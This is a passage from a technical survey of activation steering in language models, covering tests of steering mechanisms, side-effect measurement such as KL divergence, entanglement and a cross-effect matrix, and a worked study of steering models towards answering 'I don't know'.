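They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. These results support the idea that the shape of the activations affects behaviour. However, the search covered only 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary a lot, which made it easier to find a path near the natural activations.

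Curved paths can also reduce unwanted changes in other variables. Sarfati and colleagues kept the spread of the number predictions much closer to 100 by following the curve of natural activations from 300 to 700. Wurgaft and colleagues had a model learn positions on a 5 × 5 grid from its prompt. Moving along each dimension of the fitted surface changed either the horizontal or the vertical position and left the other nearly unchanged.

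Both paths in the weekday experiments start and end at the same natural averages, so the results mainly concern partial steering. They don't show that a straight push all the way to the target fails. The method also needs natural examples at intermediate values, which are easy to find for days and numbers. Neither study tested a character trait. A researcher could try it with prompts that elicit, say, five levels of sycophancy, but would first have to check that the responses differ by level and that the activations form a curve.

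### Tests that strengthen the claim about mechanism

The easiest test is to record the projections on ordinary prompts, with and without the trait, and steer no further than the values that occur there. In Grant and colleagues' example, the natural projections on the unit-length mean difference run from −0.58 to 0.58, but steering takes B1 to 0.87. If we stop at 0.58, $u_3$ stays inactive and B1 remains a B, so the false success disappears. B2 only reaches 0.29 with the full push and still becomes an A. It is therefore better to set each activation's projection to a chosen natural value than to add the same amount to all of them.

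A steered activation can have a natural projection and still be unnatural in other directions, though. After the illusory swap in the copying network, the projection is the one that the input 5 would produce, but the second coordinate is 2, a value that never occurs naturally. Researchers should therefore also compare steered activations with natural ones along other directions.

Swapping values between real inputs tests whether the differences that occur along a direction are large enough to affect behaviour. For sycophancy, the two prompts could be identical except that in one the user states a wrong opinion. The researcher swaps the projections at the last prompt token, each way, and checks whether the flattery changes with the swapped value. Swapping the whole activation at the same place, as Ma and Rui did for rhymes, shows how much of the difference in behaviour passes through that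 point. If swapping one direction has a far larger effect than swapping the whole activation, as in GPT-2's MLP, the one-direction swap is probably engaging something that the rest of the activation normally cancels or leaves inactive.

Removing a direction adds evidence that natural behaviour depends on it, but this test can produce the same illusion. Removing $(1, 1, 0)$ from the activation $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $2(-x/2) + x = 0$. The direction looks necessary because removing it makes the dormant coordinate cancel the real signal. Removal is equivalent to a swap with an input whose projection is zero, so it can create unnatural activations in the same way.

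To rule this out, researchers have to trace the effect through later layers. The LessWrong post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that we can't tell whether the features we find in a model's activations are the ones it uses unless we look at what it does with those activations downstream. Makelov and colleagues had this kind of evidence for their residual-stream direction, which lies between the heads known to write the position signal and those known to read it.

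For a trait direction, the researcher can record which attention heads and MLP units respond to steering and which respond when a prompt elicits the trait naturally. The researcher can then hold each of these components at the value it usually takes when the trait is absent, and see what changes. If this blocks steering but leaves the natural trait intact, the two use different pathways. In Grant and colleagues' network, holding $u_3$ at zero turns the steered B1 back into a B and changes neither natural A. Holding $u_1$ at zero undoes the steering of B2 and also stops the network from recognising A1, which is what we'd expect if steering had used the natural mechanism.

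## Measuring and forecasting side effects

Even when steering works through the mechanism that normally produces a trait, it can change other behaviours, because later layers may respond to the steering in more than one way. The trait score doesn't measure these changes, so someone who steers a model to be more concise may see the concision score rise and not notice that the model has stopped giving examples.

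### What to measure

Tests for side effects start with fluency, because judges and benchmarks can score broken text incorrectly. They then cover capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, factual knowledge and following instructions, and safety behaviour, including social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. As Ong, Sim and colleagues note in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering towards a harmless goal can weaken a model's refusals, so safety needs testing even when the steered trait seems unrelated to it.

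Steering can change a model's calibration without changing its accuracy, which makes the change easy to overlook. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives its chosen answers an average probability of 72%. If steering raises the average probability to 90% but leaves accuracy at 70%, the model has become badly overconfident, and accuracy benchmarks won't detect this. This could easily happen when steering towards a trait such as confidence or warmth.

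Besides the traits that people might confuse with the target, a study should test those that would do the most harm if they changed.

All of these need measuring at every steering strength, since side effects may not grow in proportion to the trait score. Suppose method A loses 1 point of maths accuracy when it raises the trait score by 20 points, and 10 points when it raises it by 40, while method B loses 4 and 8. A does less damage at the smaller increase and B at the larger one, so a comparison at only one strength could favour either method.

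### What a small KL divergence can hide

Measuring KL divergence on neutral text helps reject pushes that disrupt the model generally, but a push with a small divergence can still cause large changes in behaviour.

Suppose a model is asked whether it agrees with an opinion, and steering raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 70%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087$$

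This is a large change in the model's opinions, yet it would fall within a limit of 0.1. Averaging can hide even larger changes. If the model was certain of its next token on some prompt and steering cuts that token's probability to 5%, the divergence on that prompt is about 3. If this happens on one prompt in 50 and nothing changes on the others, the average is only 0.06, and if the neutral text contains no such prompts, the average is zero.

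Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, provide evidence that this matters in practice. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with targets that included reducing hallucination and social bias. In the standard setting, they discarded any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence exceeded 0.1 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They then measured nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ without steering and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area, their measure of side effects is

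$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Steering barely changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. But it changed social behaviours (including sycophancy and favouring particular brands) and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political opinions) by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. A researcher who checked only the KL divergence and a few reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

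The filter was still worth having. Without it, steering against hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

Squaring the changes counts improvements as side effects too, which makes sense when the aim is to change nothing else. It also prevents random noise in the scores from cancelling out, so entanglement will be somewhat above zero even for a harmless push. A random control would show how far above zero it is.

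Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, and the largest shifts were 28% and 25%. Two vectors for the same goal could also have different side effects. In Llama, two methods reduced claims that had no source, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them.

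Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, by entanglement. A method that does very little can still get a high ratio if its entanglement is low. One method scored 7.1 and 8.4 on bias in two of the models, although every successful bias intervention achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. The best ratio for hallucination in Llama was only 1.8, though the method that achieved it raised accuracy on one kind of hallucination by roughly half. Reporting effectiveness and entanglement separately avoids this problem.

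They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of prompts that needed it. This usually caused less entanglement than unfiltered steering for a similar effect. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

### Comparing steering with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a test suite for checking whether steering has fewer side effects than telling the model what to do. It covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. For each of 500 target concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. The researchers tested most of the methods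 with adjustable strength at 14 strengths.

A judge model rates how clearly a response expresses the concept from 0 to 2. Eleven other metrics measure side effects:

- fluency, and whether the response addresses the user's instruction;
- knowledge, language understanding, maths and compliance with precise instructions;
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and false refusals of harmless ones.

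To combine these metrics, Yang and colleagues subtract each steered score from the unsteered score, reverse the sign where lower is better, and divide by the width of the scale. They then take a plain average. A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

Unlike entanglement, this composite lets improvements cancel losses. If one of two metrics improves by 0.2 and the other worsens by 0.2, the average is 0, while Siu and colleagues' formula gives 0.2. The composite is useful for checking whether the model got worse overall, but it can miss a large change in what the model does. It also doesn't measure calibration. Yang and colleagues could add a calibration measure with little extra work, because they already score the knowledge and truthfulness questions from the probabilities of the candidate answers.

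Their main finding is that the activation steering methods that produced stronger concept expression than prompting all had larger composite side effects. A language model wrote the prompts, each a short steering instruction for one concept. The best of these steering methods, A-PSR, uses learned vectors at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points in the two models, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

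A separate test on 50 of the concepts shows what this means for a mean difference. All figures are on scales from 0 to 2 and compare English responses with and without the intervention, using the strength that gave each method its best overall score:

| Method | 2B: gain in concept | 2B: loss of relevance | 2B: loss of fluency | 9B: gain in concept | 9B: loss of relevance | 9B: loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
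| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Mean difference, shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the larger model, the mean difference gained less than half as much as the prompt and lost ten times as much relevance. A vector computed from randomly relabelled examples did almost nothing (last row), which confirms that the mean difference does carry the concept.

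The result doesn't depend much on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method, at any strength, beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws for each model no method did so. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, this fell to 89% for one model and 92% for the other.

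Other choices may have favoured prompting. The single-layer methods all steered at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model, and in the truthfulness experiments, steering could lose most of its effect in late layers. Both models also belong to one family. The targets are concepts for the model to mention, often in answers to unrelated questions, rather than character traits, so a persona vector might compare better or worse with a prompt.

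Yang and colleagues also tested the 50 concepts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the mean difference kept its gain of 0.31, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61, and its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Most other methods showed a similar pattern. A strength that seems acceptable in English may therefore do much more damage in another language, even if the trait score is the same.

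Steering can also have beneficial side effects. At low strengths, some steering raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the researchers reversed the direction, the gain disappeared or became a loss, so the effect came from the direction and not from just any small disturbance.

### Looking for a less damaging push

If side effects come from disturbing other features, it should help to choose the push that disturbs them least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They scale the activation $h$ and the target direction $v$ to length 1, then look for a new activation $x$ that solves

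$$\min_x\ (x-h)^\top C\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| = 1,\quad v \cdot x = a$$

The constraints keep the activation's length fixed and set its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value $a$. The matrix $C$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions in which natural activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions most. If all directions were penalized equally, the solution would simply rotate $h$ towards $v$.

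For example, let $v = (1, 0, 0)$, $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = 0.6$, and let changes to the second coordinate carry nine times the penalty of changes to the third. A plain rotation shrinks the second and third coordinates by the same proportion and gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$. The optimal solution is about $(0.6, 0.57, 0.56)$, which changes the second coordinate less and the third more. This reduces the penalty from those two coordinates from 0.155 to 0.065.

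Nguyen and colleagues support this measure by reporting that its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks they ran on Qwen2.5-14B. However, each correlation uses results from two methods at a range of strengths. Stronger steering raises the measure and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the distance moved would probably correlate well too.

The comparison with plain rotation is more informative because only the weighting differs. Averaged over all strengths, the weighted method changed accuracy by −0.25, +0.33, −0.02 and +0.29 percentage points in four models, and success in producing the target behaviour by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. With only 100 questions per benchmark, these differences are too small and mixed to show that weighting helps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest imperfect optimisation explains the cases where plain rotation did better. They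 found much larger gains over simply adding a vector, up to 20% in accuracy at the same success rate, but plain rotation seems to provide most of that benefit.

One possible reason is that $C$ describes how activations vary, not how later layers respond to changes, so the model may be very sensitive to some changes that are small when measured with $C$.

### A cross-effect matrix for 67 behaviours

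Ong and colleagues went further than either test suite by steering each of 67 behaviours and measuring all the others. The behaviours include empathy, humour, asking for clarification, caution with numbers and making only small changes to code. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behaviour, *Activation Projections and Steering* took the mean difference at the last prompt token over about 50 pairs of prompts. A behaviour counted as a valid source only if steering it moved its own score in the right direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 sources in the three models. The others remained as targets, since steering another behaviour could still affect them.

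A change in a behaviour is visible only with prompts that could elicit that behaviour. Empathy, for instance, is hard to detect in answers to coding questions. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

The researchers steered each source at five strengths within its coherent range and sampled four responses per prompt at each strength. With 96 prompts and 67 behaviours, this produced about 128,000 responses per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated each response for all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4 for all but three.

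For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores of target $j$ as the strength $\alpha$ of source $i$ increased. Its slope is

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum(\alpha - \bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}}{\sum(\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where the sums run over all 20 responses. Suppose the average scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The slope is then $1.7/10 = 0.17$ points per unit of strength. Over the full range of 4 units, this amounts to a change of 0.68 points.

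The average slope over the 96 prompts is the entry $M_{ij}$ in the cross-effect matrix. Rows correspond to the steered behaviours and columns to the measured ones. To test whether an entry differs from zero, the researchers divided it by its standard error:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\hat\sigma_{ij}/\sqrt{96}}$$

where $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slopes between prompts.

Pairing 52 sources with 66 other behaviours gives 3,432 entries to test. If steering had no side effects, a threshold of $p < 0.05$ would still produce about 172 significant results. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. This aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below 5%,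 which would be about 56 of the 1,124 effects they found in Gemma-3-4B.

In a control test, steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The test covered just six cells and one random seed, so it is weaker than the rest of the study.

### Common, structured and often asymmetric

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
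| Source–target pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of these, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mutual effects with opposite signs | 39 pairs | 95 pairs | 53 pairs |
| Variation explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

On average, a source affected between 22 and 33 other behaviours. Most of these side effects were modest, but a few were larger than many of the intended effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points.

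A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end of this pattern, and short, punchy answers are at the other. Many of the side effects are therefore changes in how much the model elaborates. Still, about half of the significant effects changed little after the researchers removed this pattern.

The pattern probably doesn't come from the judge giving longer responses higher scores for everything. In unsteered responses, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in the judge's scores. Adjusting the scores for response length also didn't weaken the dominant pattern in the matrix.

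The judge is still the study's main weakness. A second judge from another company agreed closely where it repeated the scoring (Spearman correlation 0.93). But when one author rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviours reached the agreed minimum correlation of 0.70. The matrix reliably shows how steering changes this judge's ratings, but it is a less reliable guide to the changes a person would notice.

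The most surprising result is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite directions. This happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts in half, both effects kept their direction in both halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

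### Why cosine similarity fails

Researchers often use the cosine between two steering directions to guess whether steering along one will affect the other. Any such measure is symmetric, meaning that

$$f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$$

A forecast that depends only on this number is therefore the same for the effect of $i$ on $j$ as for the effect of $j$ on $i$. If one effect is positive and the other negative, at least one forecast has the wrong sign. This holds for every symmetric measure.

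Symmetry alone doesn't explain how badly cosine similarity did, though. If up to 26% of mutual pairs have opposite signs, a perfect symmetric measure would get one of the two signs wrong in each of those pairs, but it could still get at least 87% of the signs right across all mutual effects. Cosine similarity also fails to predict much of the symmetric part of the effects.

To test how well similarity predicts side effects, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from similarity to effect on the rest, and predicted the effects involving the missing behaviour. Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and they could identify it only by measuring the side effects first.

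The same problem affects a common safety check, in which researchers consider a steering vector safe if its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is low. This similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses a steering direction to represent the source and a probe to represent the target. They build it entirely from unsteered responses, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model.

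Let $h$ be the activation at the layer where steering takes place, and $g$ the activation four or five layers later. The first step is to fit a linear map from one to the other:

$$g \approx Wh + b$$

The researchers used ridge regression, which keeps the entries of $W$ small. The second step is to fit a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score for each behaviour from the later activation:

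$$s_j \approx r_j \cdot g + c_j$$

Steering changes $h$ by $\alpha v_i$. If the map holds, $g$ changes by $\alpha W v_i$, and the score changes by

$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha\,(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the forecast of the slope, $\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$, up to a scaling factor. The constants $b$ and $c_j$ cancel because they are the same with and without steering.

This forecast can predict opposite signs. Suppose that the map leaves activations unchanged and that behaviours A and B have these directions and probes:

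| | Steering direction | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering either behaviour raises that behaviour's score by 1 per unit of strength. Steering A also raises B by $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0, which would suggest that steering one behaviour has no effect on the other.

The derivation relies on assumptions that steering may break. The map records how activations at the two layers vary together in normal use, which may not match what happens when someone changes activations at the first layer. The probes were trained only on natural activations, so they may be less accurate on steered ones. The forecast also doesn't account for feedback from the generated text, such as when an unusually warm first sentence makes the rest of the response warmer.

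### How predictable the side effects are

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects it had not seen. In one test, they predicted how a new source would affect all targets, and in the other, how all sources would affect a new target. They included only targets that the probes could detect reasonably well in unsteered text. The Spearman correlations with the measured effects were:

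| Method | 4B: source | 4B: target | 12B: source | 12B: target | Qwen: source | Qwen: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cosine adjusted for covariance | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
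| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The last row estimates how well a perfect forecast would do, based on how closely the results from two halves of the prompts agreed.

These correlations are too weak to support Ong and colleagues' conclusion that side effects are "largely predictable before steering is performed". The forecast accounts for 7% to 15% of the variation in the ranks (the squared correlations), while noise would limit even a perfect forecast to 63% to 82%. On all 67 targets, including those the probes detect poorly, the correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30. However, the forecast is clearly better than ordinary cosine in five of the six tests.

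The evidence is stronger that the forecast can predict an effect's sign. Among the tenth of effects it ranked as largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, ordinary cosine reached 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. The forecast's more certain advantage is that it also works for targets that have no valid steering direction.

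Some of the wrong signs matter little because the true effect was small. When a flagged effect was in the largest tenth, the forecast got its sign right in at least 90% of cases. But the forecast flagged only about a fifth of all effects in the largest tenth, so someone who audited only the flagged behaviours would miss most of the large side effects.

Ranking behaviours by how easily they generally move is a better way to find the large effects than using the forecast. Ong and colleagues ranked targets by their average response to all other sources and looked at the top five for each new source. Between 42% and 54% of these were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast and about 10% for guessing. However, this ranking requires a cross-effect matrix for the model.

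The probes seem to limit the forecast more than the map does. Even when the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activation, the correlations were only between 0.27 and 0.45. When they refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other sources, the correlation for a new source rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activation therefore contains much more information about side effects than a probe trained on ordinary text can extract. Refitting the probes requires many steering experiments, and each new intervention must still be run to record its change in activation. A team that often steers the same model would probably find it more useful to build that set of measurements once than to forecast from unsteered text each time.

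## A worked case: predicting and inducing "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also studied abstention, where a model replies "I don't know" instead of answering. They predicted the behaviour, induced it and measured a side effect on the same questions, using tests they had fixed in advance. The experiment therefore shows how to combine the steps covered so far.

They used the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as in their truthfulness and sentiment tests. They took 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book. They chose equal numbers of questions about subjects at four levels of popularity, so many of the subjects were obscure. Each prompt began with three example questions with answers. The last asked about an invented person, and its answer was "I don't know".

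### Turning six answers into labels

For each question, a model gave one greedy answer and five sampled ones. A program marked each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention by comparing it with PopQA's accepted answers and a list of phrases such as "not sure". The six results together put the question in a group:

| Group | Greedy answer | Sampled answers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
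| Correct | Correct | Any | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| Reachable error | Wrong | At least one correct | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain error | Wrong | None correct, at most two repeat the greedy answer | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident error | Wrong | None correct, at least four repeat the greedy answer | 259 | 83 | 576 |

If the greedy answer names the wrong director, the error is uncertain when the five samples name five other wrong directors and confident when all five repeat the greedy answer's name. The models abstained on most of the remaining questions, giving "I don't know" or similar as their greedy answer on 57% to 78% of all questions.

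Five samples are too few to find every reachable answer. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, all five samples miss it with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. Some questions labelled as uncertain errors are therefore reachable, and the reachable group is very small.

Sadeghi and Becker trained the probe on only two classes. A question counted as "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct, and the other class contained questions with at least one correct answer.

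### Predicting the outcome from the last prompt token

The prompt ended with "A:", so the last prompt token came immediately before the answer. The researchers fitted a covariance-adjusted probe on half of the questions, chose the amount of adjustment using only that half, and then used the probe to score the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped, so no probe scored a question it had been fitted on.

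They compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the answer begins with token $v$. If one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, the entropy is 0.13. If four tokens have 25% each, it is 1.39. Entropy is a strong baseline because it uses the model's own output probabilities and needs no training.

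Among wrong answers, the probe separated reachable errors from the rest better than entropy did in Llama and Gemma, by 0.13 and 0.17 in AUROC, but not in Qwen. The probe's AUROC was still only 0.61 to 0.64. When the comparison also included abstentions, the probe beat entropy in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37. Entropy is at a disadvantage in this second comparison because it is low both when the model is nearly certain to write "I don't know" and when it is nearly certain of an answer.

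Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was clear in Llama and Gemma. Qwen began some answers with a block of reasoning, and the researchers measured entropy after that block. Excluding those 107 questions raised entropy's AUROC for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.84, so entropy probably does better in Qwen too.

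But this comparison favours entropy. The two groups differ in how often samples repeat the greedy answer, which depends on the same output probabilities that entropy summarises. The probe's training data put both kinds of error in the same class, so training did not reward separating them. The activations may well contain the information needed to do so, because the model computes its first-token probabilities from the final layer's activation at the same position.

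### Steering towards abstention

For steering, Sadeghi and Becker added the mean difference between the "unknown" class and the other class, starting at the last prompt token. They again extracted it from one half of the questions and tested it on the other. As a control, they used a random direction that caused the same KL divergence on neutral text. The table shows the change in the share of abstentions, in percentage points:

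| Questions | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | Mean difference | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors | Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | Mean difference | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | Mean difference | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The mean difference had a clearly larger effect than the single random push with the same measured side effect. It also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones. But this doesn't show that the direction represents uncertainty, because stronger random pushes had the same pattern.

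The three-factor decomposition suggests a simpler explanation. If "I don't know" has a probability of 30% on a typical uncertain error and 2% on a confident one, responsiveness, $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, is 0.46 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The same push would then have more effect on the uncertain error, whatever the direction represents. The researchers did not measure this.

Steering rarely helped the models find a correct answer. It corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of reachable errors, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. The questions were too few to read much into these differences.

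Llama had far more correct answers than uncertain errors, so even a small percentage-point loss of correct answers affected many questions. Steering made it abstain on 63 questions it had answered correctly, while removing about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones. Counting only these groups, steering Llama is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. The results were much better in Gemma, which lost 5 correct answers and avoided about 60 uncertain errors and a dozen confident ones.

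The probe also steered well here, producing 73% to 100% of the mean difference's effect on uncertain errors. For truthfulness, the best detector had usually steered much worse. The probes chosen for abstention probably did better partly because some of them lay closer to the mean difference.

### Steering only the questions the probe flags

A gate can reduce the side effects of steering by applying it only when the probe predicts that the model has no correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker flagged a question if its probe score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores on held-out questions that the model answered correctly. This should leave about nine in ten correct answers unchanged.

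Their preset test required the gate to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and pay at most half of the cost on correct answers. Only Qwen passed:

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gain kept | 65% | 84% | 95% |
| Share of cost paid | 33% | 29% | 80% |
| Correct answers lost without the gate | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Correct answers lost with the gate | 21 | 4 | 4 |

In Llama, the gate left too many uncertain errors unsteered. Loosening the threshold didn't help, because any threshold that kept 80% of steering's benefit also kept more than half of its harm. Gemma failed because the gate saved only one of five correct answers, and it would have passed with two more. Qwen passed, but the result is fragile because repeated runs disagreed on about 14 of the 4,000 questions, as many as the correct answers at risk from steering.

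An entropy-based gate passed in Llama, with 90% of the gain and 46% of the downside, but failed in the other two models. So the probe isn't clearly a better gate than entropy, which the model already provides.

Steering everything less strongly also loses fewer correct answers, and the preset test doesn't show whether a gate is better than that. The researchers therefore compared the probe gate with ungated steering at a strength that lost the same share of correct answers. The gate gave larger gains on uncertain errors in every model: 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. This is better evidence that the gate is useful, though its advantage is large only in Qwen.

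### What the direction represents

It would be natural to call this direction "not knowing the answer", but the labels don't justify that name. Abstentions make up 82% of the "unknown" class in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. If $s$ is that share, the mean difference is

$$d = s\,(\bar{h}_{\text{abstain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{some correct}}) + (1-s)\,(\bar{h}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{h}_{\text{some correct}})$$

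In Qwen, wrong answers therefore have a weight of only 8%. As Sadeghi and Becker also point out, the direction mainly separates questions the model is about to abstain on from questions it can answer correctly. Adding the direction may simply make the words "I don't know" more likely.

The prediction results fit this reading. On all questions, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 in Llama and Gemma, but among wrong answers, where predicting abstention can't help, it was barely above 0.6. (The small, noisy group of reachable errors may explain part of the drop.)

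The probe may also be detecting that a question's subject is obscure. When transferred from one model to another with a linear map, it achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Much of the signal it detects must therefore be common to the models, and could simply be whether the name in the question is famous. A baseline using PopQA's popularity figures would test this.

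Comparing wrong answers with correct ones, and leaving out abstentions, would give a more informative direction. If steering along it still produced "I don't know", the effect would be harder to explain as a direct push towards those words. One could also ask the model to abstain in another way, such as by choosing a numbered option.

The experiment supports the second claim most strongly, because moving activations along the direction can make the model abstain. It supports the first claim with a qualification, since the probe predicts whether any of the six answers will be correct but is weak at distinguishing kinds of error. It doesn't test the third claim. To test it, the researchers could remove the direction on the many questions where the models already abstain and see whether they start guessing.

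### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) address the third claim more directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argue that models decide whether to answer by comparing an internal estimate of confidence with a threshold.

Researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. They measured confidence as the calibrated probability of the chosen option. They then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second in all four models. In GPT-4o, confidence was a much stronger predictor than question difficulty or topic. A strength of this design is that confidence was measured before abstention was available, so the measure can't include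 the decision to abstain.

The steering experiment used only Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin, with $C_i$ as the model's confidence in option $i$:

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They subtracted the mean activation of 25 low-margin questions from that of 25 high-margin ones. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions. Averaged over the steered layers, abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

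This direction has an advantage over the one from PopQA because the model had answered every question in both groups correctly, so neither group contains abstentions. The groups still differ in the model's confidence in the option to abstain, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. Steering may work partly by promoting that option.

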